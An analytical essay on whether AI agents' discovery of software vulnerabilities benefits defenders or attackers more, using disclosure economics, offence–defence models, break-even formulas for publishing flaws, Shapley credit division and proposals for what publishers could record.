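Organisations that can patch only a few flaws at once do better if they choose carefully which to patch first. CISA told US federal agencies to fix PHP2Shell within three days of adding it to the catalogue. It generally advises giving priority to flaws that attackers are already using, that they can exploit automatically, or that affect systems open to the internet. Of the 43 flaws in Rapid7's count, 34 required no login or user action, so an organisation could start by looking for such flaws on its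 public servers.

Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws than rely on faster patching. They suggest rewriting critical software in languages such as Rust, which prevent many common memory errors, and adding protections that block whole types of exploit. A hospital would benefit from these changes only when it next replaces its scanner.

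## On balance, do defenders or attackers gain more?

Defenders who can fix their own software quickly will probably gain more from AI agents' findings than attackers will, while people who can't update will probably lose. It is much harder to say which side gains more overall, because that depends on how many flaws remain after everyone has searched, which nobody knows.

Anthropic expects defenders to win in the long run. It wrote in May 2026 that models like Claude Mythos Preview will let developers catch flaws before they release software. A flaw fixed before release needs no update, so attackers have no patch to study. But Anthropic also warned of new risks in the meantime, while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Anthropic sells such models, so it has a reason to be hopeful about the long run, but others share its worry about the interim. In an October talk, Stenberg predicted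 that maintainers' backlogs would grow and called this an opportunity for attackers. Project Zero's researchers think that a flaw reported today puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported last year, according to ITPro.

Some researchers think there is no single answer. According to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, it makes sense to discuss the offence–defence balance (the relative ease of attacking and defending) only for specific operations and adversaries. For example, a thief who will take any company's customer records has an easier job than a spy who needs one minister's email.

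Others think the evidence can't settle the matter yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the effect of defensive AI on the balance as an open question, since tools that detect flaws may also help attackers. Schneier couldn't make sense of Anthropic's figures in June. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, because the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is reasonable advice for a policymaker, but anyone who wants to know whom AI has empowered still has to ask which side it favours.

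### Sparse or dense?

Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, considered whether the US government should fix the flaws it finds or keep them for spying. He thought the answer depended on how many flaws software contains. Each fix makes an attacker's work noticeably harder if flaws are sparse, because he may not find another, but if they are plentiful he will find a different one to use. According to OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government*, the security expert Dan Geer summarised this as the question of whether flaws are "dense or sparse".

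Suppose a program has ten flaws. Defenders fix eight, and an attacker finds two of the original ten at random. The chance that at least one of the attacker's two flaws still works is 1 − (8/10 × 7/9), or 38%. If the program has 1,000 flaws, and defenders still fix eight and the attacker still finds two, the chance is over 99.9%.

Schneier believed that flaws were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others. If so, fixing the easy ones can help a lot even if thousands of hard ones remain, because attackers are most likely to find the easy ones. Tools that remove a whole class of mistakes help even more.

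### Can finding flaws do more harm than good?

Publishing a flaw that attackers would never have found can leave users worse off. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper first presented in 2004, worked out when a researcher should report a flaw. If she reports it, the supplier publishes a fix, and attackers then use the flaw against people who haven't installed it. If she keeps quiet, there is no harm unless an attacker finds the flaw too. But if one does, he attacks in secret until somebody notices, and the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting therefore reduces the expected harm only if:

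p × (S + O) > O

Here p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, S is the harm from secret attacks, and O is the harm after the flaw becomes public. If S is $1 million and O is $4 million, reporting is worthwhile only if p is above 80%. If users installed fixes faster and O fell to $1 million, the threshold would fall to 50%. AI raises p by helping attackers rediscover flaws, but it may also raise O by speeding up exploits.

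Rescorla then tried to estimate p from the rate at which people found flaws. If a program has few flaws, the rate should fall as people find them, and they will eventually find most of them. If the rate stays the same for years, the program must have very many flaws, so the chance that anyone finds a particular one is low. He looked at one version each of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux and found no clear fall in the rate. He concluded that there was no good evidence that searching for flaws was making software safer.

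The database Rescorla used didn't reliably record when each flaw had entered the code. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter worked out those dates from the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. Among flaws already in the code in May 1998, they counted 58 reports in the first half of the next seven and a half years and 28 in the second. Their statistical model suggests that people had found about two-thirds of these old flaws by the end. The number left to find was therefore falling, but slowly, since the typical old flaw lasted at least 2.6 years.

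Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so some of the fall may reflect a loss of interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities in Mozilla's code changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so a change in the number of fixes may partly reflect a change in effort. Still, Shi, Zou and colleagues got a similar result to the OpenBSD one in a longer study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, which followed OpenBSD until 2020 and Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable, although their developers weren't necessarily writing safer code than before.

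### When both sides search harder

AI agents make searching cheaper for everyone. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. In their model, a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them at random, and defenders find D at random. The share that defenders miss is (N − D) / N, so the expected number of flaws that only attackers know about is:

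Z = A × (N − D) / N

The middle column of the table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws. In the last column, defenders fix only 12% of the flaws they find, which is the share of the flaws reported by Anthropic that maintainers had patched by November 2026.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix 12% |
|---|---|---|
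| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 88 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and then help defenders. The two sides mostly find different flaws when each finds only a few, but once each finds most of them, defenders have already found nearly all the flaws that attackers could find.

In the model, a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it. That simplification was reasonable when finding flaws was the hard part, but in the last column attackers keep gaining no matter how well both sides search. The 12% should rise as maintainers work through their backlogs, so this column describes a temporary state. How long it lasts depends on how quickly people can check, write and install fixes.

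Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that the flaws one side finds are independent of those the other finds. They point out that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defenders. Before AI agents, this overlap seems to have been small. In a model by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, it was 9% for young software and 0.8% for mature products, according to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*. The duplicate reports of 2026 suggest that the overlap among honest finders has grown. If the overlap between defenders and attackers has grown too, each fix is now more likely to remove a flaw that attackers have found or would find.

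### Are searchers running out of flaws?

Flaw counts are rising in the most heavily searched projects, which should be the first to show a decline if AI is using up the supply of undiscovered flaws. Firefox's count jumped when Mozilla tried Mythos Preview. According to Stenberg's talk, there were similar jumps in spring 2026, when Chrome fixed 127 flaws, up from 30, and Apple fixed at least 52, up from 20. ITPro reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities across all software by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025.

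Firefox had been getting less vulnerable for years before that jump, so it was probably running out of only the flaws that the people and tools of the time could find. A better model could find others, as happened with FatFs. To test whether the total number of remaining flaws is falling, somebody would have to search the same code every year with the same model and budget. Counts of published flaws can't show this, because the models and the number of searchers keep changing.

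In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) suggests looking at the age of the flaws that projects fix. If AI tools can find almost everything, projects should soon be fixing only mistakes they made recently. For now, many of the flaws are old. The two PHP2Shell flaws had been in PHP for decades, and in a remark published with Stenberg's April post, a developer describes "a long backlog" of bugs, some more than ten years old. Such finds don't mean that software is getting worse, since the flaws were already there.

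A fall in the average age of the flaws being fixed would be encouraging only if the number of new flaws didn't rise. Suppose a project fixes 50 old flaws and 10 new ones this year, then 10 old ones and 50 new ones next year. The average age would fall sharply, but the project may just be making five times as many mistakes.

Severity is another possible sign. Stenberg says new findings tend to be less serious, and he expects the wave of reports to slow eventually. curl may be running out of serious flaws, or AI tools may be reporting trivial ones that people used to ignore. An Anthropic researcher found a serious flaw in curl in the autumn, so at least one had survived all the earlier searches.

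### Does AI-written code add flaws faster than people remove them?

Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than developers add new ones. Suppose developers add 20 flaws a month to a program, and defenders remove 5% of those present each month. The number of flaws settles at 400, because defenders then remove 20 a month, as many as developers add.

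If AI-written code doubles the additions to 40 a month and AI searches raise the removal rate to 20% a month, the number settles at 200, so defenders are better off despite the extra mistakes. But if overloaded maintainers still remove only 5% a month, it climbs to 800.

Nobody can fill in these numbers for real software yet. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases. They didn't count flaws, but their result suggests that the number of flaws reaching users may grow much less than the amount of code.

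The amount of new code may also be a poor guide to the number of flaws. People later found four flaws in the 2.2 million lines that one OpenBSD release added or changed, but 14 in the 0.4 million lines of another. The smaller release introduced encryption software, where mistakes are more likely to affect security and more people look for them. Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between the size of a change and the number of flaws, though they had only eight releases to compare. OpenBSD's developers wrote that code long before AI agents existed, and agents might introduce more or fewer flaws than they did. If an agent checks every change before release and somebody acts on what it finds, AI-written code could be safer than the older code around it.

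### Why one flaw can be enough

An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to consider all of them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls this a structural advantage and predicts that AI will increase it, because AI helps attackers search and choose targets at scale. Rescorla cites an older version by Ross Anderson, who argued that having many hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker because finding one is much easier than finding them all.

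Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each one that defenders leave unfixed. If they fix 50, he is almost certain to find at least one of the rest. If they fix 95, his chance is still 67%, and if they fix 99 it is 20%. The first 50 fixes barely reduce his chance of finding a flaw, and most of the reduction comes from the last few.

But a flaw often gets an attacker only part of the way. He may also need to get past a password, a limit on what the program can do and an alarm. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates the chance that at least one of many attacks gets through every layer:

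L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Here p is the chance that one defence fails, n is the number of defences, and N is now the number of attacks. If each defence fails one time in ten, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks succeeds is 63% against three defences but only 0.1% against six. It would take a million attacks to raise the chance against six defences to 63%, so adding three defences offsets a thousandfold increase in attacks.

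This result depends on the defences failing independently. In the PHP2Shell attacks, the firewalls ran the flawed software, so one mistake could defeat two layers. Attackers can also learn from failure, so Lohn adds a version in which a defence stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, and the defender relies on catching the attacker while he is still trying. With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to beat, and a 5% chance of detection at each attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers succeeds is under 5%. A large company might manage that many defences, but Lohn notes that an exposed web service may have few.

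Defenders also have advantages that a count of flaws doesn't include. A company can search its own private code, and coordinated disclosure gives it early notice of what others find. Most importantly, it can fix the code, which stops an exploit from working against every customer who installs the fix. In *Security Technology Arms Race 2021*, Dowd (2021) divides an attacker's work into finding a flaw, writing a reliable exploit and keeping it working. Fixes and redesigns make it harder to keep an exploit working, even when many other flaws remain.

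Attackers can also read open-source code. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the legal scholar Peter Swire argued that this openness still helps defenders more, because software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and knowing about them prompts programmers to improve the code. That argument depends on the project having programmers with time to respond.

### Which defenders?

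Companies that own their software have all of these advantages, and Mozilla has most of them even though its code is open. If defenders gain more than attackers in the long run, such companies and their customers should benefit first.

Volunteers can change the code but often lack the time. Resilient Cyber's *Vulnpocalypse* cites a survey by the software company Tidelift in which 60% of open-source maintainers were unpaid, and 61% of those worked alone. A lone volunteer who is already behind on reports can't take advantage of early notice.

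Large users, such as banks and hospitals, mostly can't change the software they run, but they can install fixes and add layers of defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that any long-run advantage for defenders depends on companies spending money on defence. A hospital that puts off this spending while attackers get better tools will fall behind, even if its suppliers' newest software is excellent.

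Other people's fixes don't protect those who can't update. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, D is zero for the owner of a camera that never receives updates. If attackers find 90 of the camera's 100 flaws, they can use all 90, and every published fix for the same code helps them find more. The owner gains from safer code only when she replaces the camera, so the interim lasts until then for her.

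### What would change these views?

Anthropic's long-run optimism would look much weaker if repeated searches of Firefox or curl with the same model kept finding as many serious flaws each year, or if AI-written software reached users with more flaws than defenders could remove. It would look stronger if the number and age of serious flaws both fell steadily while people kept searching as hard.

There is already some evidence against the view that attackers win in the interim. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly attacked flaws rose much more slowly than the number of published ones, so attackers have not used most of what the searches revealed. The interim would look less dangerous than Project Zero fears if break-ins stayed flat even after anyone could download a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Tracing many break-ins to flaws that finders had not yet reported or maintainers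 had not yet fixed would make it look more dangerous.

If the outcome depends on the software and its users, well-staffed companies should become safer than small organisations and owners of old devices. That view would be much less convincing if break-ins fell equally fast for all of them.

If existing data can't show whether defenders or attackers gain more, answering the question would take better measurements. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier describes a proposal by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain to sort existing security statistics into threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and to track the trends in each. Separating them would help because damage may rise, fall or stay the same when the number of published flaws reaches a record.

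Finders could also publish how much their results overlap, which would help others estimate how many flaws remain. If two teams independently find 40 and 50 flaws in the same program, and 20 are the same, a simple estimate of the total is 40 × 50 / 20, or 100. The teams have found 70 different flaws, so about 30 would remain. If both teams used the same AI model, the true number is probably higher, because they would tend to miss the same flaws.

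## How can an assessor judge who gains when the users cannot be counted?

An assessor who can't list the users of a public output can still divide the people it might affect into classes, such as small organisations or unskilled attackers, and estimate what each class gains. For each class, she needs to know how many members the output reaches, how many of those can use it, how many could have done the same without it, and how long they take to act. Most of these numbers will be guesses based on a few facts, so she should give them as ranges.

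### Estimating gains by class

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* is a good basis for these estimates. It argues that a publication helps attackers only if they can understand and apply it, and helps them less if they would have found the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers. The same applies to defenders, but their gain also depends on whether a fix exists and how hard it is to spread.

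In simplified form, the share of a class that gains is:

G = a × u × (1 − c)

Here a is the share of the class that the output reaches, u is the share of those people who can use it, and c is the share of those users who would have had the same ability anyway. The table uses invented ranges for an advisory that comes with a patch.

| Class | Reached (a) | Able to use it (u) | Able anyway (c) | Gain (G) | Delay |
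|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 95–100% | 70–90% | 5–20% | 53–86% | Weeks |
| Small organisations | 30–70% | 20–60% | 0–10% | 5–42% | Months |
| Owners of old devices | 0–5% | 0–10% | 0% | Under 1% | Often never |
| Intelligence services | 100% | 95–100% | 50–90% | 10–50% | Hours to days |
| Criminals with some skill | 80–100% | 40–80% | 5–30% | 22–76% | Days to weeks |
| Unskilled attackers | 20–60% | 1–30% | 0–2% | 0–18% | Weeks to months |

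The assessor calculates the low end of each gain from the lowest a and u and the highest c, and the high end from the highest a and u and the lowest c. The true range is probably narrower, unless the assessor's guesses are all wrong in the same direction.

Among the attackers, criminals with some skill gain most. They can apply the knowledge but not discover it, a position *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* calls the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a working exploit brings people with very little skill into this zone, while a bare description mostly helps those who can do the rest themselves. AI agents that write exploits probably bring in less skilled people too, so the 1–30% for unskilled attackers is the guess most likely to go out of date.

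The gain is a share of a class, so the size of the class matters too. If there are 1,000 criminals with some skill and 100,000 unskilled attackers, a gain for 76% of the skilled criminals reaches 760 people, while a gain for 18% of the unskilled attackers reaches 18,000. An assessor who considers only the most capable attackers would miss most of these people. She also has to compare delays. If criminals need only a week to exploit a flaw and a small organisation takes three months to patch it, the organisation is worse off until it does. Owners of old devices gain almost nothing and become less safe with each attacker who gains.

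### What should the gain be compared with?

The value of c depends on the baseline, the situation without the output. Estimates of marginal risk, the risk that a new AI model adds, also depend on a baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing this risk in models that anyone can download. An assessor describes the threat and the likely attackers, then the risk that already exists, then the existing defences. Next she looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could deal with it, and states her assumptions.

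In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to automated searches for vulnerabilities and judged the added risk low, partly because they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with such a model. That judgment is now out of date, but they wrote down their assumptions, so later readers can check which still hold. They assumed, among other things, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

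They acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against the added risk, cover dangers nobody has thought of, or get different organisations to coordinate. It also deals with the release of a model, whereas an assessor of public outputs faces thousands of findings from many publishers.

Few assessors make the comparison. Six of the seven earlier studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined were incomplete by their standard, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against existing tools. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more careful procedure that first estimates each risk without AI, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates what AI adds. An assessor of a security advisory could likewise first estimate the break-ins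 each class would suffer without the advisory, and then consider its effect.

An assessor who keeps moving the baseline can miss a growing risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines that AI companies could use, including human performance, the models available at some past date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Suppose a hospital has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, and ten publications each add half a percentage point. Each increase looks small when measured from the level just before it, but together they raise the chance to 7%. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns of it. An assessor can avoid it by keeping the same baseline date for a series of publications.

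She should also express increases in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if heart attacks and sharks both killed 5% more people, nearly all the extra deaths would come from heart attacks. It also warns that if companies include the risks they expect from competitors in their baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Publishers can make the same excuse by saying that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* sets that argument aside and asks what policy one would want the whole field to follow, though it does count what attackers would have found for themselves. That seems right for a publisher deciding what to do, but a historian studying what one advisory changed would also have to count what other publishers would have released.

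### What frameworks for many agents cover

Frameworks for multi-agent risk deal with harms that several agents cause together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. It also describes seven conditions that make such failures more likely, such as private information and feedback loops.

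A flood of vulnerability reports fits this scheme fairly well. If the finders only want safer software, they are miscoordinating when they all report the same flaw. If they also compete for credit, the flood is a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense, which includes any outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for anyone. But Hammond and colleagues leave out risks that a single system could pose in essentially the same way, so they don't cover one agent's advisory that helps a criminal. They also say they almost entirely neglect the benefits of having many agents.

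In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) instead ask who governs the agents. One organisation may control them all, several may agree on common rules, or the agents may interact on public infrastructure where nobody is in charge. Agents that search open-source code are mostly in the last situation, since a project such as OpenSSL has no authority over the people who run them. The report helps an assessor work out who could act on a problem, but it concentrates on what agents do to one another, so it has little on maintainers who receive too many vulnerability reports or hospitals with unpatched servers.

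An assessor of public outputs therefore has to combine the two approaches and add the benefits to the analysis herself. The marginal-risk frameworks provide a comparison with a baseline, and the multi-agent ones give reasons why many agents' combined work may differ from what each one does alone.

### When does publication leave attackers with fewer opportunities?

The following calculation uses invented numbers for illustration. Suppose finders publish U flaws that have no patch and P flaws that have one. The share of systems that have installed the patches is i, and the chance that attackers would have found any given flaw anyway is r. A flaw that attackers can use against every system counts as one opportunity, and a flaw they can use against a tenth of systems counts as 0.1.

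If nobody publishes anything and nobody fixes anything, attackers have r(U + P) opportunities. After publication, they can use all U unpatched flaws everywhere and the P patched flaws on systems without the fix, which gives them U + P(1 − i). The change is:

U(1 − r) + P[(1 − i) − r]

Publication therefore reduces attackers' opportunities only if:

r > [U + P(1 − i)] / (U + P)

If finders publish only the patched flaws, the unpatched ones have the same effect with or without publication, so the comparison can leave them out. The threshold is then 1 − i. The table assumes that 90% of systems have installed the patches.

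| What finders publish | r must exceed | Opportunities if r is 50%: without publication | With publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 unpatched and 70 patched flaws | 37% | 50 | 37 |
| 70 patched flaws, with 30 unpatched withheld | 10% | 50 | 22 |
| 88 unpatched and 12 patched flaws | 89% | 50 | 89 |
| 12 patched flaws, with 88 unpatched withheld | 10% | 50 | 45 |

The split of 88 unpatched flaws and 12 patched ones matches the share of Anthropic's reported flaws that maintainers had patched by November 2026. Anthropic hasn't published all the unpatched ones, and by this calculation, publishing them immediately would be a bad idea unless attackers were almost certain to find them anyway. Publishing only the patched flaws lowers the threshold to 10% in both cases, but it does much more good when there are 70 patches to publish than when there are 12.

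The highest rough figure for r from 2026 is about a third, and it counts honest finders rather than attackers. If attackers also find a third, publishing the mix of 30 unpatched and 70 patched flaws raises their opportunities slightly, from 33 to 37. Publishing only the patched flaws cuts them to 17.

Installation takes time, so the result also depends on when the assessor does the calculation. About 29% of the vulnerable PHP services had a fixed version nine days after the PHP2Shell patches. With i at 29%, the threshold is 80% for the mix of 30 and 70 flaws and 71% if finders publish only the patched flaws.

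The formula treats all flaws as equal, but maintainers tend to patch the worst ones first. If each of the 12 patched flaws matters as much as five of the others, the threshold falls from 89% to 64%. The formula also assumes that attackers read everything and have the skill to use it. If they can use only half of the published flaws they wouldn't have found themselves, the threshold falls from 37% to 23% for the mix of 30 and 70, but only from 89% to 80% for the mix of 88 and 12.

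Another simplification makes publication look better than it is, by crediting it with some fixes that a project might have made quietly anyway. Most opportunities for a break-in don't lead to one, because attackers leave most published flaws alone.

### Three agents find the same flaw

Suppose three AI agents each find the same flaw in a library, and nobody else would have found it. If any one of them hadn't run, the other two would still have found it, so each agent's marginal contribution is zero. An assessor who adds up these contributions would conclude that the agents achieved nothing, even though the flaw would not have been found without them.

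The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit in 1953. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, and give each one credit for whatever its arrival adds. The Shapley value is an agent's average credit over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of agents, S is a group that doesn't include agent i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is what the group would have achieved. The sum runs over all such groups. When three agents find the same flaw, agent i adds something only if it arrives first, when S is empty, so its share is 0! × 2! / 3!, or one third. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that Shapley values always add up to what the whole group achieved, and that agents that contribute equally get equal shares.

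Marginal contributions can also add up to more than the total benefit. The OpenSSL fix reached Red Hat's customers through the work of Claude, Calif, Ustinov and Red Hat. If all four were irreplaceable, removing any one would have left the customers without a fix, so each has a marginal contribution of one whole fix, and together they add up to four. The Shapley value instead gives each of them a quarter of the one fix.

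An assessor needs both kinds of credit. Someone deciding whether to pay for a third agent should look at its marginal contribution, which may be zero. Someone who wants to know what the agents did for users should start with the total, and use Shapley shares if she has to divide it. The same distinction applies to harm. If three companies each publish the same exploit, each can truthfully say that its publication made no difference, but together they gave the exploit to every attacker who couldn't have written it.

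Shapley values get hard to calculate as the number of agents grows, because n agents can form 2ⁿ possible groups, or over a million with 20 agents. *MACIE* (2025), which describes a method for explaining what groups of agents do, estimates the values from a random sample of groups. For vulnerability searches, the larger difficulty is that nobody knows what most of those groups would have found.

Fair credit can also encourage bad choices. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, consider a creator who can reach the same result in several ways. Suppose a developer can write her own weak fix, worth 10 to users, or adopt a stranger's better one, worth 100. If all the value of the better fix comes from the stranger, the Shapley value gives her 10 for the weak fix and nothing for the better one. If she cares only about credit, she will choose the weak fix. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove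 that this problem affects every credit rule that meets certain basic fairness conditions, even conditions weaker than Shapley's.

They also show that dividing the value equally among everyone who could have contributed to some version of the result avoids this problem. The developer would then get 50 for adopting the better fix and 5 for writing her own. But people would also get credit for work that nobody used. AI companies that compete on numbers of findings may face a temptation similar to the developer's, since checking a rival's report or reviewing its patch might help users more but would add nothing to their own totals.

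### When small reports add up to an overload

An assessor who looks at one finder at a time can also miss harm to maintainers. In the earlier example, the project's maintainers have 80 hours a month and need six hours per report. Suppose ten finders each send them three correct reports a month. One finder's reports take 18 hours, which the maintainers could easily manage, but all ten finders' reports take 180 hours, 100 more than the maintainers have.

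No finder would cause an overload alone. But if any one of them stopped, the excess would fall from 100 hours to 82, so each finder's marginal contribution is 18 hours. These contributions add up to 180 hours, nearly twice the real excess. The Shapley share splits the real excess equally, at 10 hours each. Hammond and colleagues describe a related difficulty with agents that learn together, where it may be unclear whose actions caused a good or bad result.

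The overload may begin without anyone noticing. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that such harm can develop through many uses without any single event revealing it, and that it depends partly on how earlier actions change later ones. For example, each fix that curl publishes leads other people to search for similar mistakes. An assessor would therefore learn more from a project's backlog over a year than from studying any one report closely.

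A limit on each finder works only if it accounts for how many reports the others send. Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on how fast an agent, or a group of agents working together, can act. A limit of three reports a month would change nothing in this example because the ten finders already keep to it. To work, the limit would have to hold them to about 13 reports between them, or roughly one each.

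One operator can also run many agents under different names. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people. A project would therefore need to limit operators rather than agents. But in open environments no authority issues identities to agents, and the tools to monitor whole populations of agents don't exist yet.

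### Which unknown is most worth measuring?

The break-even calculation depends most on r, the chance that attackers would have found a flaw anyway. With 30 unpatched and 70 patched flaws, raising r from 5% to 90% improves the case for publication by 85 opportunities, while raising the installed share from 30% to 90% improves it by 42. The installed share is also easier to observe, because scans and update reports give a rough figure for some programs. Almost all the evidence on r comes from people who report what they find.

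Finders could estimate r from their existing backlogs, though nobody should delay a report to collect such data. Suppose a company holds 1,000 confirmed flaws it hasn't had time to report, and investigators later discover that attackers used 20 of them during the wait. Attackers must then have known about at least 2% of the flaws. The true figure could be much higher, because investigators miss some attacks and attackers don't use every flaw they find.

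An assessor could also test tools that attackers can get, to estimate how many of the published flaws attackers could have found themselves. If a model that anyone can download finds 60 of 100 recent flaws when researchers run it repeatedly on the old code, attackers with no better tools could have found about 60% with the same effort. They probably would have found fewer, since many attackers don't search that code at all. The model's training data must not include the published flaws, or the test would overstate what it can find.

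A better estimate of r wouldn't always change the decision. With only 12 patches for 100 flaws, publishing everything makes sense only if r exceeds 89%, so money would do more good if spent on patches. Patching 70 flaws instead of 12 would lower the threshold to 37%.

### What publishers could record

Publishers could narrow most of these ranges without knowing who their users are.

| Record for each finding | What it helps to estimate |
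|---|---|
| Dates of discovery, report, patch, release and publication | How long each step takes |
| Dates of independent reports of the same flaw | Rediscovery by honest finders |
| Model used, cost, and share of search runs that found the flaw | How easily an attacker could repeat the search |
| Date of the first known attack | Attackers' speed, and a minimum for r |
| Hours spent on checking and fixing | Overload |
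| Share of systems with the fix, by broad type of user | Who is protected, and when |

The share of search runs that found the flaw would be especially useful, and only the finder can supply it. If an agent finds a flaw in 14 of 20 runs, others who use the same model will probably find it too, but they may not if it finds the flaw in only one. Publishers should also record which organisation ran the agent, so that an assessor can count an operator with 500 agents once, although this record does not identify the users.

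Only the last row of the table needs data from users, and a publisher can collect that without learning whether any particular machine is vulnerable. Each machine makes a virtual coin toss before it reports. If the coin lands heads, the machine reports truthfully whether it has the fix. If it lands tails, the machine tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Statisticians call this method randomised response. A thief who stole the records could not tell which of the "no" answers were true, but the publisher can still work out the overall share:

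Share of "yes" answers = 0.5 × i + 0.25

If 70% of machines answer "yes", then i is 90%. With 10,000 machines, the estimate would usually be within about two percentage points. The publisher should discard network addresses and leave out small groups, because a figure for "hospitals in one town" might describe a single hospital. Machines that never check for updates would be missing, so the estimate would probably be too high.

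Finally, before release, publishers should write down their estimates of r and i, the baseline date, and what would make them repeat the assessment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends explicit triggers for reassessing AI models, because a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow. For a security finding, good triggers would be the first public exploit or the release of a downloadable model that can write one.
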